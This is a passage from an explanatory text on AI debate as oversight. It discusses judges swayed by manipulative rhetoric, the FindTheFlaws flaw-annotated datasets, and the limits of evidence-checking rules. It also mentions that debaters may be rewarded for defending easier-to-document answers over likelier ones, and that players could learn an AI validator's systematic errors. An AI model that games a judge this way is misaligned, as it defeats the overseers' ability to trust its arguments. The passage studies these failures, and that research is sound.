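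Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from rhetoric either. When one side used a manipulative style, judges who relied on physical evidence chose that side in 31 of 45 cases (69 per cent), compared with 62 per cent for all judges who gave explanations. The judges also could not check the evidence, because they had not read the stories. The experiment therefore suggests that the kind of evidence matters, but it cannot show that directing judges toward physical evidence would make them more accurate.

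Studies of oversight usually record only whether the verdict was right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that a judge may reject a wrong solution without finding what is wrong with it. Such a judge counts as accurate but may be relying on a habit that fails on harder questions. *FindTheFlaws* provides five sets of questions, on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with solutions in which experts have confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. Researchers can use these to test whether a judge or critic has found the flaw. This requires experts who already know the answer, so it can help evaluate an oversight method but cannot check verdicts on questions that nobody can answer.

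### Questions with little to check

Some true answers are hard to support with checkable evidence. In 26 per cent of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the right answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14 per cent it depended on large inferences beyond the text. A strict rule about evidence can make such cases worse. Suppose the judge in the earlier example ignores everything that a program cannot confirm. This might reduce b_F from 0.30 to 0.10, but if the case for the right answer depends on tone and implication, a might fall from 0.2 to zero. The right answer would then win 45 per cent of the time, the same as without the rule.

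Recchia and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem. Suppose a debater must argue about which word is most likely to come next in a technical document. It may have learned from many examples which word is likeliest without being able to explain why. If another word is easier to defend, debate may reward the debater for choosing that one. Requiring checkable evidence would probably strengthen this incentive, because the requirement favours whichever answer is easiest to document.

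Many questions have some parts that a program or a reference work can confirm. In an argument about whether a city should build a tram line, a debater can cite passenger numbers, construction costs and the results of similar projects, and a validator can check each of them. It cannot settle how to weigh shorter journeys against higher taxes, or whether another city's experience is a good guide. Developers could ask an AI model to validate these points too, but that model would be a judge, and players could learn its systematic errors.
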